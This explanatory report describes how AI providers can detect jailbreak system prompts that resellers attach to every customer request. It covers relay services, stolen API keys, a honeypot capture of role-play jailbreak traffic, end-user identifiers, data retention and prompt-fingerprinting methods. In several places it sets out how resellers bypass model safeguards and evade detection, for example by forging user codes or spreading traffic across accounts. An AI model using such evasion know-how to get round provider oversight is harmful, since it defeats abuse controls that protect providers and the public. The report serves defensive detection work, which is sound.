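# How AI providers detect a jailbreak system prompt resold to many users

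## How one jailbreak prompt is sold to many customers

Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI sell access to their large language models in two ways. People can use the company's own chat product, or developers can connect their software to the model through an application programming interface (API), which takes text from the software and returns the model's answer. A shop's help desk, a tutoring app and a coding assistant may all use the same model this way. Their users usually have no account with the company that provides the model, and many do not know which company it is.

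An AI provider, the company that runs a model and sells access to it, trains the model to refuse some requests and bans some uses in its terms. A jailbreak is text written to make the model produce what those rules forbid. Some resellers write one jailbreak, attach it to every request their customers send, and charge for the result. To stop them, the provider has to identify the accounts that repeatedly send a jailbreak, without cutting off the many honest products that also attach one fixed text to every request.

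Providers publish little about how they detect resold jailbreak prompts, so any outside account of their detectors is partly a reconstruction. Outsiders have to rely on the public documentation of the interfaces, the cases that providers and security firms have chosen to describe, and known techniques for recognising repeated text.

### The path of one request

An end user's requests reach the provider through an account holder, the person or firm whose account and key are used to send them. The key is a secret string that the provider issues to an account. Anthropic, for instance, requires one in the header of every request to identify the account. The end user types into the account holder's product and usually has no account with the provider.

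A customer types a question into the reseller's chat page, which sends it to the reseller's server. The server checks that the customer has paid, adds the jailbreak prompt and an API key, and sends the complete request to the provider. The provider, which never sees the chat page, checks the key, runs the model on the whole text and returns the answer with a count of the tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure and bill text). The reseller's server then passes the answer to the chat page and reduces the customer's balance. The customer never sees the key or the jailbreak prompt.

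A request from a harmless product has the same parts. Here is a mock one from a garden shop's help desk:

| Part | Content in the mock request | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Key | A secret string in the header | The provider issues it; the shop's server attaches it |
| Model name | claude-opus-5-5 | The shop |
| System prompt | "You answer questions for a garden shop. Keep to two sentences." | The shop |
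| Earlier turns | A question about when to plant tulips, and the model's answer that October suits them | The end user and the model; the shop's server sends them again |
| New user text | "And how deep?" | The end user |

The system prompt is the set of instructions that the account holder places before the end user's text. A persistent jailbreak prompt is a jailbreak that the account holder keeps in the system prompt and sends with every end user's request. In the table, replacing the garden shop's system prompt with the jailbreak is enough to turn its request into the jailbreak reseller's.

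A follow-up question such as "And how deep?" makes no sense without the earlier turns, so they are sent with it. The interfaces that developers use normally keep no memory between calls. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes its interface as stateless, meaning the developer sends the full conversation every time. OpenAI's *Conversation state* likewise describes each request for text as independent of the last. The system prompt must also be sent each time. A customer who asks twenty questions causes the reseller's server to send the jailbreak twenty times, and a thousand such customers cause it to send the same text twenty thousand times. This repetition makes detection possible, because a computer can look for a strange text that arrives twenty thousand times, while a single copy is easy to miss.

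There are exceptions, but the provider can still see the prompt in each of them. Anthropic has a beta feature, message threads, that stores the conversation on its servers so that the developer sends only new messages. A thread expires five minutes after its last request, and a reseller would still have to send the prompt again for each new conversation. OpenAI lets a developer continue a stored conversation, but according to *Cancel a response*, a page of OpenAI's interface reference, the instructions from the previous response do not carry over. OpenAI also lets developers save a prompt on its platform and refer to it by an identifier. The developer then doesn't need to send the text with each call, but OpenAI stores it, which if anything makes detection easier.

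Anthropic allows developers to write the earlier turns in a request themselves, including turns they attribute to the model. Anyone reading a request as evidence therefore can't assume that the conversation it shows took place.

### Four businesses that can look alike

A wrapper is a product that adds a system prompt and an interface to someone else's model. The garden shop's help desk is a legitimate example. It sends one prompt thousands of times on behalf of people the provider cannot identify, and it may well keep the prompt secret so that competitors do not copy it. A resold jailbreak produces the same traffic. The two differ in what the prompt is for, which the provider cannot determine by counting repetitions.

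A relay passes customers' requests to a model through accounts it controls, and may add a prompt to them. Most of the relays investigators have described offer low prices, or access from a country the provider does not serve. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) describes resellers in Beijing who advertise openly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram, take payment in yuan and forward each request through accounts registered abroad. An occupant of an office building in the city's Haidian district told The Information that six of the building's roughly 30 tenants were in this business.

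In *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, Lenhard (2026) found that almost every relay he examined ran on one of two free programs, one-api and new-api. The operator loads the program with keys. For each request, the program picks a key, forwards the request, returns the answer and charges the customer the usage times a multiplier set by the operator. Many companies use the same programs to share their accounts among staff. Lenhard thinks an operator crosses the line by loading the program with stolen, leaked or pooled keys and reselling access against the provider's terms. Some routers, such as OpenRouter, resell access openly. In *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, Qian acknowledges that a relay sounds functionally identical to these routers, but says the difference is that the routers charge standard rates under contracts with the providers.

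If a relay adds no prompt, the provider has no jailbreak to recognise. Any system prompt comes from the customer's own software and varies with that software. The provider can still object to the relay, but has to detect it by other signs.

For some services, the jailbreak is the selling point. Xanthorox is the clearest example. Its sellers presented it on underground forums as an independent model, but Google's threat researchers reported in February 2026 that it relied on jailbroken commercial APIs and open-source connecting software. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* names Gemini, Google's own model, as one of the underlying models. Some variants of WormGPT, a chatbot brand aimed at criminals, were built similarly. Customers of these services pay for a model that does not refuse, and most of what the seller adds is the persistent jailbreak prompt.

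The best-measured way apps deceive their own users is by misrepresenting which model they provide. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited three "shadow APIs", services that claim to pass customers through to official models. It found widespread differences in behaviour from the official versions and, for some endpoints, evidence consistent with false claims about which model was answering. Qian, describing what appears to be the same audit, reports that access that resellers labelled Gemini-2.5 scored 37% on a medical benchmark, compared with about 84% for the official version. The provider whose name is on the product may not be able to see this deception. If a reseller swaps an expensive Anthropic model for a cheap one from the same company, Anthropic receives a normal request for the cheap model, and if the reseller swaps in another company's model, Anthropic receives no request.

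The categories overlap. Xanthorox broke the providers' rules and also misled its customers about what they were buying. A relay can later add a jailbreak without changing anything else about its business, so a provider that has identified an account as a relay still does not know whether the account is sending a jailbreak.

### Why the reseller keeps the jailbreak on its own server

If a seller sells the text of a jailbreak prompt, any buyer can copy it and pass it on, so the seller gets paid only once. Buyers have to paste the prompt into their own accounts, which they put at risk each time they use it. When the provider changes its model and the jailbreak stops working, every buyer has to notice the failure, return to the seller and install a new version.

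Keeping the jailbreak on a server removes most of these problems, though this is inferred from how such a service works, because sellers do not publish their business plans. Customers need no skill because they type a plain request and the server adds the jailbreak. When a jailbreak fails, the seller fixes it once, and every customer's next request uses the new version. Customers never see the text, so they cannot take it elsewhere and have a reason to keep paying every month. When the provider closes an account, it closes one the reseller was using, so the customer loses only some time. This kind of access also attracts people who cannot use accounts of their own. *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024), from the security firm Sysdig, reported that sellers of stolen access were serving people whom a provider had already banned, as well as buyers in countries under sanctions.

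The server also gives the seller a copy of every prompt and answer that passes through it. Qian reports that several Chinese developers think relays make their real profit by reselling these logs, for instance as training data for other models. Whether operators do this systematically remains unverified. Customers of a jailbreak service are more exposed than people buying cheap coding help, because they give a stranger a record of requests that a provider would have refused.

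Selling one prompt to many customers also has two drawbacks. The first is that the provider bills for all the text the model reads, including the system prompt, every time. It charges much less for an opening stretch of text that it has recently processed and still holds in a cache, so any account holder, honest or not, saves money by leaving the system prompt unchanged. Qian notes that relays which switch frequently between accounts lose this saving, and that their customers then pay full price for text that would otherwise be almost free. The second drawback is that every customer depends on the same prompt, so one successful block ends service for all of them, although one repair also restores it for all.

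### Accounts that the reseller opened

The reseller needs a working account or someone else's key to send requests. The cheapest accounts come with free credit. The best-documented business built on them is Poison Claude, which researchers at Okta, a login and identity software company, described in a 2026 study of discount token sellers. They found ads for more than half a dozen of these sellers on underground forums and messaging platforms, with typical discounts of 70% to 90%.

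Poison Claude sold access to four of Anthropic's models for cryptocurrency. After paying, a customer received a key issued by Poison Claude that worked only at the service's own address. The customer then changed a setting in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so that it sent requests there instead of to Anthropic. The service forwarded each prompt and returned the answer. Its operators explained on their website that they could charge 5% to 15% of the official price per token because they collected and pooled Amazon Web Services accounts that came with bonus credit. Amazon was then offering new customers $100 in credit, usable on Bedrock, its platform for running other companies' models, and another $100 for completing certain tasks. Okta thought the Bedrock access probably came from fraudulent registrations.

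Resold at 5% to 15% of the official price, $100 of free credit brings in $5 to $15. That is hardly worth the trouble of opening an account by hand, so the operator must obtain accounts in bulk at almost no cost and keep replacing them as the credit runs out. A single service is therefore likely to appear in the provider's records as a long series of small, short-lived accounts.

The operators also left a status page public, which listed 881 total users and 872 active ones. These are the operators' own figures, and Okta does not report how the software defined "active". It would be very unusual for 99% of users to have used the service recently, so the word may only mean accounts that nobody had disabled. The page also didn't show how much each customer used the service. By this count, the business had hundreds of users, but to the companies upstream it looked like a collection of unrelated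 new customers.

Okta describes no jailbreak in Poison Claude's service, which makes it a plain relay despite its name. A second service in the study, Ecomagent, also had fewer than 1,000 users and attributed its prices to startup credits. Google offers AI startups up to $350,000 in such credits. A sample answer in Ecomagent's documentation contained an identifier of the type Google's cloud platform produces, but Okta's own test of the service returned none. Before publishing, Okta alerted Anthropic and Cloudflare, the network company that handled traffic to Poison Claude's site. Cloudflare put a phishing warning on the main site but, as of July 16, 2026, had declined to act on a second domain used by the service.

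Free credit is only one way to supply a relay with usage. Qian lists others, including unused quota bought from other customers, corporate and educational discounts, and a $200-a-month flat-rate subscription that the reseller divides among several people. Prices can be very low. Lenhard found a package that offered $3,333 worth of Anthropic usage for 425 yuan, or about 0.13 yuan for each dollar of usage at official prices.

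### Keys that belong to someone else

The alternative is theft, which security firms call LLMjacking. According to *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026), it usually starts when someone installs a pirated game or similar program containing malware, which copies API keys and session tokens from the machine. A session token keeps a browser logged in, so a thief who replays it needs no password. Kirk's team at Okta examined one collection of this stolen data that appeared on Telegram on August 2, 2026. It came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries and held thousands of valid session tokens for technology and AI companies, along with dozens of working API keys.

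The victims pay for the usage. Kirk cites a software architect with an unexpected bill of $25,000 and an organisation that lost nearly $1 million. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Google's incident responders have seen similar losses, with some organisations losing more than $100,000 in a single day and totals reaching up to $1 million before anyone revoked the access. The responders also observed that thieves obtain the keys, while gateways called "LLM Mixers" combine the stolen access and resell it. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) gives the example of Jet Night, which sells an unlimited plan for about $60 a month and which Google believes runs on stolen keys. Storm-2139, a network that Microsoft sued, combined stolen keys with tools for getting around a model's safeguards.

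Customers of these services do not handle the stolen credentials. Wiz, a cloud security company, investigated an incident in which attackers put a free relay program in front of several compromised accounts so that they could share access without revealing the credentials. Lenhard reports that some operators do not need a key, because they send their customers' requests through other companies' support chatbots that have no strict limits on what they will answer. Willison (2026), a software developer, writes that this market has made him more cautious about putting his own model-based applications online.

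If the reseller opened the account, the account holder is the offender, even if the registered name is false. If the reseller is using a stolen key, the account belongs to a legitimate customer, such as a bank or retailer, with a normal history and a real contract, and the reseller's requests are mixed in with the customer's own. A jailbreak found in that account is evidence against someone the provider has never dealt with, and closing the account would punish the customer whose key was stolen.

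## What the provider sees in the account's traffic

Providers have the full record of a jailbreak service's requests but almost never publish it. In 2024 the security firm Permiso obtained such a record by leaving a working key where thieves would find it and saving everything they sent. Permiso's *When AI Gets Hijacked* covers models and prompts that are long out of date, but it is still one of the few public records of this traffic as the recipient sees it.

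### A role-play service recorded in 2024

Permiso had investigated several break-ins in which attackers used its clients' Amazon accounts to run models on Bedrock. None of the clients had turned on the setting that saves prompts and answers, so Permiso could see that someone had called the models but not what they had used them for. On June 25, 2024, it took an account of its own that had the setting turned on and put a key to it in a public file on GitHub. Attackers tried the key within minutes. Over the next six weeks, visitors from twelve networks tested what the key could do, and on August 5 one of them began sending thousands of requests.

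In two days Permiso recorded more than 75,000 successful calls, about 26 a minute. Nearly all came from a single address at a hosting company in Moldova. The prompts contained jailbreak templates that circulate in online role-play communities, along with the names of fictional characters. Almost all the conversations were sexual, and some involved child sexual abuse. Permiso concluded that the attacker was running a role-play chat service. According to Krebs on Security (2024), the experiment cost Permiso $3,500, mostly for these calls.

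Amazon noticed the exposed key on the first day and warned Permiso. On August 1 it restricted the key, but the restrictions did not cover Bedrock. It cut off the account's use of Bedrock on August 6, about 35 hours after the surge began. Amazon told Krebs on Security that the researchers had deliberately ignored good practice and chosen not to act on its warning. In October, Amazon added Bedrock to the services it blocks when it finds an exposed key.

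The capture is an imperfect guide to what providers see. Every request in Permiso's account was abuse, whereas a real victim's account also contains the victim's own requests. The operators it caught were also probably among the careless ones, since Permiso found that a popular relay program refuses by default to use a key whose owner is saving prompts.

### The text of the requests

An automated check can scan all the text sent to the model. In a jailbreak service, requests open with the same jailbreak prompt, followed by text from unrelated customers. One customer asks in Portuguese about a bank's login page, another wants a horror story in English, and a third pastes in code with Russian comments. Spelling, punctuation and sentence length also vary from customer to customer.

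The garden shop's help desk produces the same pattern, except that most of its questions are about plants. A general writing assistant would show as much variety as the jailbreak service. Variety is good evidence that many people share an account, but that is true of every successful wrapper. A narrow range of subjects doesn't show that an account is legitimate either, since nearly all the traffic Permiso captured was on one subject.

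A mismatch between the system prompt and the users' questions is more informative. If the system prompt describes a garden shop and users ask for malware, someone has probably found the shop's chatbot and is using it to access the model for free, which makes the shop a victim. A jailbreak service usually has no mismatch, because the operator wrote the system prompt for such questions. Legitimate products also get a few stray requests from curious visitors.

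The system prompt can vary between requests. A role-play service typically keeps its general instructions and changes the character description, so only part of the prompt repeats. Legitimate companion and game apps build their prompts the same way.

The provider also has the model's answers. When a Claude model declines a request, the response can include a machine-readable refusal label and a category such as "cyber", according to Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference page for its main interface. A provider can therefore count refusals by account without anyone reading a conversation. A jailbreak service's refusals should probably jump when its prompt stops working and fall again once the operator changes the prompt's opening. An honest wrapper should have a low and fairly steady count, produced by a few of its users, though a new model or a badly worded system prompt can also make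 its refusals jump.

### Volume, timing and source

Even without the prompt's text, each request leaves a record. A sample entry from Amazon's logs in the Permiso report includes the time, source address, sending software, key, model and reason the call failed, but none of the prompt.

The table compares what such records would probably show for a jailbreak reseller and for an honest wrapper. Providers have not published figures for either, so the entries are based on how the services work.

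| Signal | Jailbreak reseller | Honest wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Rises with the number of customers; jumps when the operator adds a new key to its pool | Rises with the number of customers; jumps after a launch or press coverage |
| Simultaneous conversations | More than one person could type | The same for any busy product; one developer's automated agents can also produce it |
| Hours of activity | Follow the customers' waking hours, or run all day if they live in many time zones | The same; overnight batch jobs add activity at odd hours |
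| Prompt-cache hits in new conversations | Frequent while the prompt stays the same and the traffic stays on one account | Frequent in any well-built product |
| Source addresses | A few rented servers; with a stolen key, these appear alongside the owner's own | A few rented servers, often the same ones for months |

Requests usually arrive as separate calls, so the provider has to work out how many conversations are happening at once. It can do this by matching the earlier turns repeated in each request. A request that contains the text of a previous request, the model's answer to it and one new question almost certainly continues the same conversation. After grouping requests this way, the provider can count how many conversations were active in any given minute. This count can exceed the number of people, since one person can keep several conversations open.

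Prompt caching, which makes repeated text cheaper, also measures repetition. For each request, Anthropic's API reports how many tokens the server read from the cache. A cached opening lasts five minutes by default, or an hour if the developer chooses. Suppose a system prompt has 2,000 tokens and a customer starts a new conversation with a 100-token question. If the server reads 2,000 of the 2,100 tokens from the cache, another request with the same opening must have arrived shortly before. Later messages in a conversation are less useful for detecting shared use, because they repeat earlier turns and would produce cache hits even if only one person used the account.

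Anthropic's servers also already compare prompts to help developers find out why a request missed the cache. The developer supplies the identifier of the previous response, and the server compares the "prompt fingerprints" of the two requests. A prompt fingerprint is a short value, computed from a prompt, that lets a computer recognise the text again. Anthropic describes this as a diagnostic tool and does not mention abuse.

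The provider learns less from a wrapper's source address than from that of a person browsing the web, because it normally sees the address of the account holder's server. The Moldovan address in Permiso's capture hosted no public service, and the investigators could trace it no further. The requests were sent with two common programming libraries that many honest developers also use. The provider learns more from changes in the address. If a retailer's key has been used from one data centre for a year and thousands of requests suddenly arrive from another country, theft is a reasonable first guess, although the retailer may only have changed hosting companies. Permiso also recommends looking for long-lived Amazon keys whose requests appear to come from a web browser, which it says rarely happens legitimately.

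### The account's records

The provider knows when an account was opened, how its holder pays and what they entered at registration. A short-lived account is weak evidence of reselling, because students, hobbyists and start-ups who try a model and lose interest leave the same kind of account as a reseller who keeps opening new ones for the free credit. A payment card shared by several accounts is stronger evidence that they are connected, but web agencies also use one card to pay for several clients' accounts.

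Registration details can connect accounts even when they are false. At the time of Permiso's experiment, Amazon required customers to fill in a form with an organisation name, a website and a reason before using some Bedrock models. The attacker often entered the same Brazilian web address. A real company would also repeat its address across its accounts, so an investigator would still have to check whether the company was connected to those accounts. If a hijacked account already had a completed form, attackers reused it. Identity checks make false details harder to supply, and TechRadar reports that Anthropic has introduced them for certain capabilities.

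If the key is stolen, all these records describe its owner. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that extortionists stole a target's AI keys and used one for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, though they did not resell access.

### What does not reach the provider

The provider does not normally learn the end users' names, devices or network addresses, and it does not know how many of them there are. The 75,000 calls that Permiso recorded could have come from 750 people who sent 100 messages each or 7,500 people who sent ten each.

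The traffic also doesn't show the account holder's advertising. An advertisement for a chatbot that never refuses would reveal much about the account's purpose, but it appears on a forum or in a Telegram channel, and nothing in the request points to it. The provider knows what it charges the account holder, but not what the customers pay. It also can't see the interface, where an honest company might check ages or explain what the product is for, and a jailbreak seller might offer a menu of forbidden subjects.

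The account holder can also change both requests and answers, for example by blocking or translating a request or shortening an answer before the customer reads it. Honest wrappers do this routinely. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises developers to limit what users can type and, where possible, to return answers from a checked collection. The prompts in the provider's records therefore show only what the account holder's server sent, and the customer may have asked for something milder or much worse.

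Permiso had every prompt and answer from the service it recorded, but it never established which service it was. Almost every character name it looked up also existed on Chub, a site where people create and share role-play characters, and Permiso treated this as circumstantial evidence. Chub told Krebs on Security that it runs its own models on its own equipment, and that people can use many other interfaces with their own keys. Because users share the characters, a matching name is weak evidence about who operated the service.

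### End-user identifiers

OpenAI and Anthropic both let the account holder attach an end-user identifier to each request, which supplies some of the missing information about who is asking. The identifier is a code that stays the same for each person without revealing who they are. Account holders usually make it by hashing a username or email address, which means running it through a function that always turns the same input into the same string and is hard to reverse.

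OpenAI's field, `safety_identifier`, replaced an earlier one called `user`, according to OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier*. The company asks for a string unique to each user but accepts a session ID for visitors who have not logged in. It recommends the field for products with individual users but does not require it.

The code lets OpenAI act against one end user before it acts against the whole organisation. OpenAI says in its documentation on safety checks that it sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. An organisation that repeatedly reaches the high levels receives errors and a warning email, and if the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off its access to the model. When requests carry a code for each user, OpenAI may delay an answer to one user while it runs more checks. In a high-confidence case it blocks the user's code, and every later request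 carrying that code returns an error. OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock a code, so a mistaken block stays in place. It also expects the account holder to stop blocked users from returning under a new account.

The documentation still refers to GPT-5 when describing this system, although its sample code uses a newer model. It says OpenAI may currently restrict individual codes over biology and chemistry, but doesn't say this about any other subject, so it is unclear whether OpenAI would block a single code over malware or sexual role-play.

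Anthropic's equivalent is `metadata.user_id`. The field takes a random or hashed code of up to 512 characters, and Anthropic "may use this id to help detect abuse". Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* says that the field is optional and that the codes let the company pinpoint violations more precisely. Neither that page nor the reference page describes an automatic block like OpenAI's. Anthropic instead advises account holders to warn, slow down or suspend users who repeatedly break the rules.

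A newer Anthropic feature, still in beta, lets an account holder provide much more than a code. The account holder can register a profile for each customer and name that profile in its requests. Anthropic's *Create User Profile* distinguishes an individual user of a product from a company to which the account holder resells access, so an honest reseller has an official way to declare its business. The profile can hold a country, the customer's sign-up date, and hashes of a name and an email address, but all of these details are optional. The account holder supplies them, and Anthropic's *User Profiles* notes that "Anthropic does not verify them". The account holder can separately send a customer a link to Anthropic's verification portal, which at least puts the customer in direct contact with Anthropic.

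Honest intermediaries can also pass along a code for each end user. Vercel, which runs a gateway to other companies' models, lets developers set these codes. OpenRouter combines the developer's code with other information into a hashed identifier and sends that to the provider instead. The provider can then tell a legitimate gateway's users apart without learning their names.

All these systems depend on the account holder to tell the truth. Take a service with 1,000 customers who send 20 requests each:

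- If the reseller omits the codes, the provider has 20,000 requests and one account. It can act against the account or against single requests, but it cannot single out a customer. The omission proves little, since many honest developers never fill in an optional field.
- If the reseller merges its customers under one code, that code appears to belong to a tireless person who writes in several languages and holds dozens of conversations at once. Blocking it cuts off every customer who shares it. An honest developer can produce the same picture by mistakenly entering the company's identifier in place of the user's.
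- If the reseller invents a code for each request, the provider appears to have 20,000 users who each asked one question. A block then hits a code that nobody will use again. Session codes for anonymous visitors also produce many short-lived users, but a conversation should normally keep the same code from one message to the next. A follow-up that repeats earlier turns under a different code is a sign that something is wrong.

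OpenAI warns that an entire organisation can lose access after repeated violations, so false codes do not protect the account itself.

A reseller has a strong reason not to supply accurate user codes, because they would help the provider detect a jailbreak service. In a legitimate tutoring app with 1,000 users, perhaps five might make nearly all the forbidden requests, and the provider could block those five and leave the rest alone. If 600 of the 1,000 made such requests, and all their requests began with the same instructions, the provider would have good reason to look at the person who wrote the instructions. These numbers are invented, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says that it makes this comparison, but it requires only the codes and a count of violations.

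### Accounts whose text the provider does not keep

Hospitals, law firms and other businesses with sensitive data often do not want a provider to keep their prompts. The usual solution is zero data retention, under which Anthropic does not store prompts or responses after it returns the answer, according to its *API and data retention*. Anthropic has to approve the arrangement, and it makes exceptions where it needs the text to comply with the law or combat misuse. According to Anthropic's explanation of the agreements, it also keeps the results of its safety classifiers, which are programs that estimate whether a text belongs to a forbidden category.

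The model and the classifiers have to process the prompt, so a check that runs while the request is being answered can still examine all of it. Later, without stored text, an investigator who found 10,000 high classifier scores from one account in a week could not tell whether the same opening caused them all, or compare that week's prompts with a jailbreak discovered a month afterwards. Under its ordinary rules, when its classifiers flag a chat, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the scores for up to seven.

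A stored fingerprint could fill part of this gap, because it lets the provider compare prompts without keeping their text. Whether the provider may keep a fingerprint for such a customer depends on their agreement. Traffic counts and billing records are less of a problem, since the provider has to count usage to charge for it.

Zero data retention requires approval, so a reseller who opens accounts in bulk for their free credit is unlikely to have it. A stolen key is a bigger problem because, if its owner is an organisation with zero data retention, the thief's requests probably receive the same treatment as the owner's.

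Anthropic changed its data retention policy twice in 2026. From June 9 it required 30 days of retention for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, its most capable models at the time, even for customers with zero data retention. The rule applied on every platform that offered the two models, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs. Businesses objected, and the company dropped the requirement in September when it released the 5.1 versions (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). It introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it says will eventually give customers the privacy of zero data retention. Anthropic now calls the older zero data retention arrangement "Legacy ZDR".

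Anthropic still requires customers in its cybersecurity access programme to allow data retention so that it can monitor for misuse, except for some organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models.

### Models reached through a cloud company

A customer can also reach a model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which divides the evidence between that company and the model's developer. In the Permiso case, the account was with Amazon, which detected the exposed key and eventually cut off access. Anthropic, which had made the model, told Permiso that it knew of the jailbreak techniques and was working to fix them. Amazon replied that the techniques were not specific to its version of the models. Permiso had to approach both companies, and it gave each the complete prompts and the activity logs. The case does not show what either company could already see.

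The owner of the account may see less than either of them. According to Krebs on Security, Bedrock's logs leave out prompts and answers unless the customer chooses to record them. Anthropic advises Bedrock customers to activate private storage if they want to review this text themselves. A business whose key has been stolen may therefore have a huge bill and no record of what the thief's customers asked. Some automated checks do not depend on the saved text. Amazon scans for publicly exposed keys and offers customers alarms for unusual spending and a service that looks for signs of intrusion.

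The cloud company's name does not show who handles the data. Amazon also sells access to Claude Platform on AWS, which AWS describes as "a third-party offering provided by Anthropic". It uses Amazon's permissions system but follows the same retention policy as Anthropic's own interface. While the 30-day rule was in effect, the retention period was the same on every platform, but the company that processed the stored data depended on the platform.

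A reseller with accounts at several of these companies spreads its traffic among them. Each company might see a modest number of requests with the same odd opening, and none would know how large the service is unless they compared findings.

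## Recognising the same prompt across requests and accounts

A reseller can also split its traffic among many accounts at one provider. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a relay that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. If a reseller's accounts all send the same system prompt, the provider can use that prompt to link them.

### What providers have disclosed

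Anthropic's post is among the clearest public statements that a provider looks for repeated prompts. It concerns distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges, sent through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It published a prompt similar to those it had seen, which tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. An honest company could have written that prompt, but it stood out because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

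Anthropic says it has built "behavioral fingerprinting systems" and tools for finding coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts, but it doesn't name the algorithms. It also doesn't say whether it uses these tools against jailbreak resellers, though detecting them is a similar task. In September 2026, Anthropic described a campaign by Alibaba, which added a fixed prompt to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning. At its peak, the campaign generated nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts.

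According to Anthropic in the same report, DeepSeek checked incoming requests for certain strings to recognise customers using coding tools such as Claude Code, then secretly relayed some of their requests to Claude. OpenAI (2026) cited repeated wording as evidence of who was behind a group of ChatGPT accounts, whose prompts kept using terms typical of people connected with China's public security system. An analyst could notice those terms by reading the prompts, so this is weak evidence that OpenAI matches prompts automatically.

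The rest of this procedure is inferred from standard methods for finding repeated text. Search engines and builders of AI training datasets use these methods on billions of documents, and a large provider certainly has the resources to use them too.

### From one request to a group of accounts

The table follows a mock system prompt through the procedure.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Isolate the system prompt | "You are Fern, the assistant for Hill Garden Shop. Today is 3 May 2026. Answer in two sentences." |
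| Normalise it | you are fern the assistant for hill garden shop today is 3 may 2026 answer in two sentences |
| Replace changing fields | you are [name] the assistant for [business] today is [date] answer in two sentences |
| Compute a fingerprint | A short code |
| Compare and group | The code matches prompts from three other accounts |
| Count | Four accounts, 2,100 conversations |

The system prompt is easy to isolate when the account holder puts it in the field meant for it. Normalising the text removes differences in capitals, punctuation and spacing that don't affect the meaning. Dates follow a few recognisable patterns, so a program can replace them reliably. Names are harder to replace, but the program can line up many prompts from one account and mark the places where they differ.

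Without this replacement, one product can look like thousands. Anthropic found a China-based studio that ran more than 4,700 AI personas on its dating apps over two weeks. If each persona's name and biography were part of the system prompt, a simple count would have shown thousands of different prompts. Replacing too much makes different products look the same. If a program removed every detail from the garden shop's prompt, the remaining text would also match the prompts of many unrelated help desks.

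The provider should count conversations as well as requests, and check how the conversations are spread across accounts. One account with 30,000 conversations under one prompt looks like a successful help desk, but 300 accounts opened in the same month, each with 100 conversations under the same unusual prompt, deserve a closer look.

### Exact hashing

The simplest fingerprint is a hash, a short code computed from the text. SHA-256, a standard hash function, gives every text a 32-byte code, and changing one letter produces a completely different code. The provider can compute the code when a request arrives and look it up in a table, which takes a tiny fraction of the time needed to run the model. If two codes match, the texts are practically certain to be identical.

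Any edit that survives normalisation defeats exact matching. Software can also break it by accident. This happened in July 2026 with LiteLLM, a program that forwards requests to many companies' models. When customers used Claude Code through Amazon's Bedrock, a new version moved some system instructions to a different part of the request. Wang, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), who work at LiteLLM, report that the answers remained correct, but the prompt cache, which needs an exact match with earlier text, stopped matching much of what it received. For the customers who reported the problem, cache hits in active sessions fell from about 90% to between 25% and 45%, and daily spending doubled or tripled. A fingerprint of the whole request would have failed in the same way, which is a good reason to isolate the system prompt first.

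### Overlapping word sequences

Small edits are common even when nobody is trying to hide anything. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) gives examples of web documents that differ only in a few scattered places. These differences make exact matching less effective, but a program can still recognise such documents by comparing the short runs of words they share, a technique the textbook chapter *Finding Similar Items* calls shingling.

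Take the instruction "answer every question in two short sentences". It contains five overlapping three-word sequences, beginning with "answer every question" and "every question in". If A and B are the sets of sequences from two prompts, their Jaccard similarity is the number of sequences they share divided by the number that appear in either:

J(A,B) = |A∩B| / |A∪B|

Changing "two" to "three" leaves two shared sequences out of eight, so J is 0.25. A one-word change lowers J far less in a long prompt. In a prompt of 1,000 words with no repeated sequences, changing one word in the middle replaces three of the 998 sequences, and J remains above 0.99. Moving a paragraph also lowers J only slightly, since only the sequences at its edges change. Rewording every sentence removes most of the overlap.

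Jaccard similarity works badly when one text is much longer than the other. In *On the resemblance and containment of documents*, Broder paired it with containment, the share of one text's sequences that also appear in the other. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, compared 407 system prompts from 62 companies, most of them leaked or reconstructed by outsiders. One was the prompt that Anthropic publishes for Claude Opus 4.8, which has 3,344 words. A leaked version has 24,784 words and contains 94% of the published prompt's five-word sequences, but their Jaccard similarity works out at only about 0.13 because most of the longer text has no counterpart in the shorter one. A provider that already has a copy of a jailbreak should therefore use containment to look for it inside longer prompts.

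Comparing two prompts takes little computation, but a million different prompts form about 500 billion pairs, and comparing them all takes a lot. Leskovec (2024) explains in his Stanford course on mining large datasets that the usual solution is to sort items into buckets so that similar ones are likely to land together, and to compare only those that share a bucket. This method misses some similar pairs because they land in different buckets.

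### MinHash and banding

MinHash replaces a prompt's long list of word sequences with a short list of numbers. The program produces each number with a different hash function, by hashing every sequence and keeping the smallest result. Across two prompts, every distinct sequence is equally likely to produce the smallest result, so the prompts get the same number only if that sequence appears in both. The probability of this is J, the share of the prompts' distinct sequences that they have in common.

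Comparing one number from each prompt gives only a yes or no, so the program repeats the process with, say, 100 different hash functions. The share of numbers that match between the two prompts estimates J. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which used MinHash to clean a collection of Somali web pages, gives the standard error as the square root of J(1 − J)/k, where k is the number of hash functions. With 100 functions and a true similarity of 0.5, the estimate is typically off by about 0.05.

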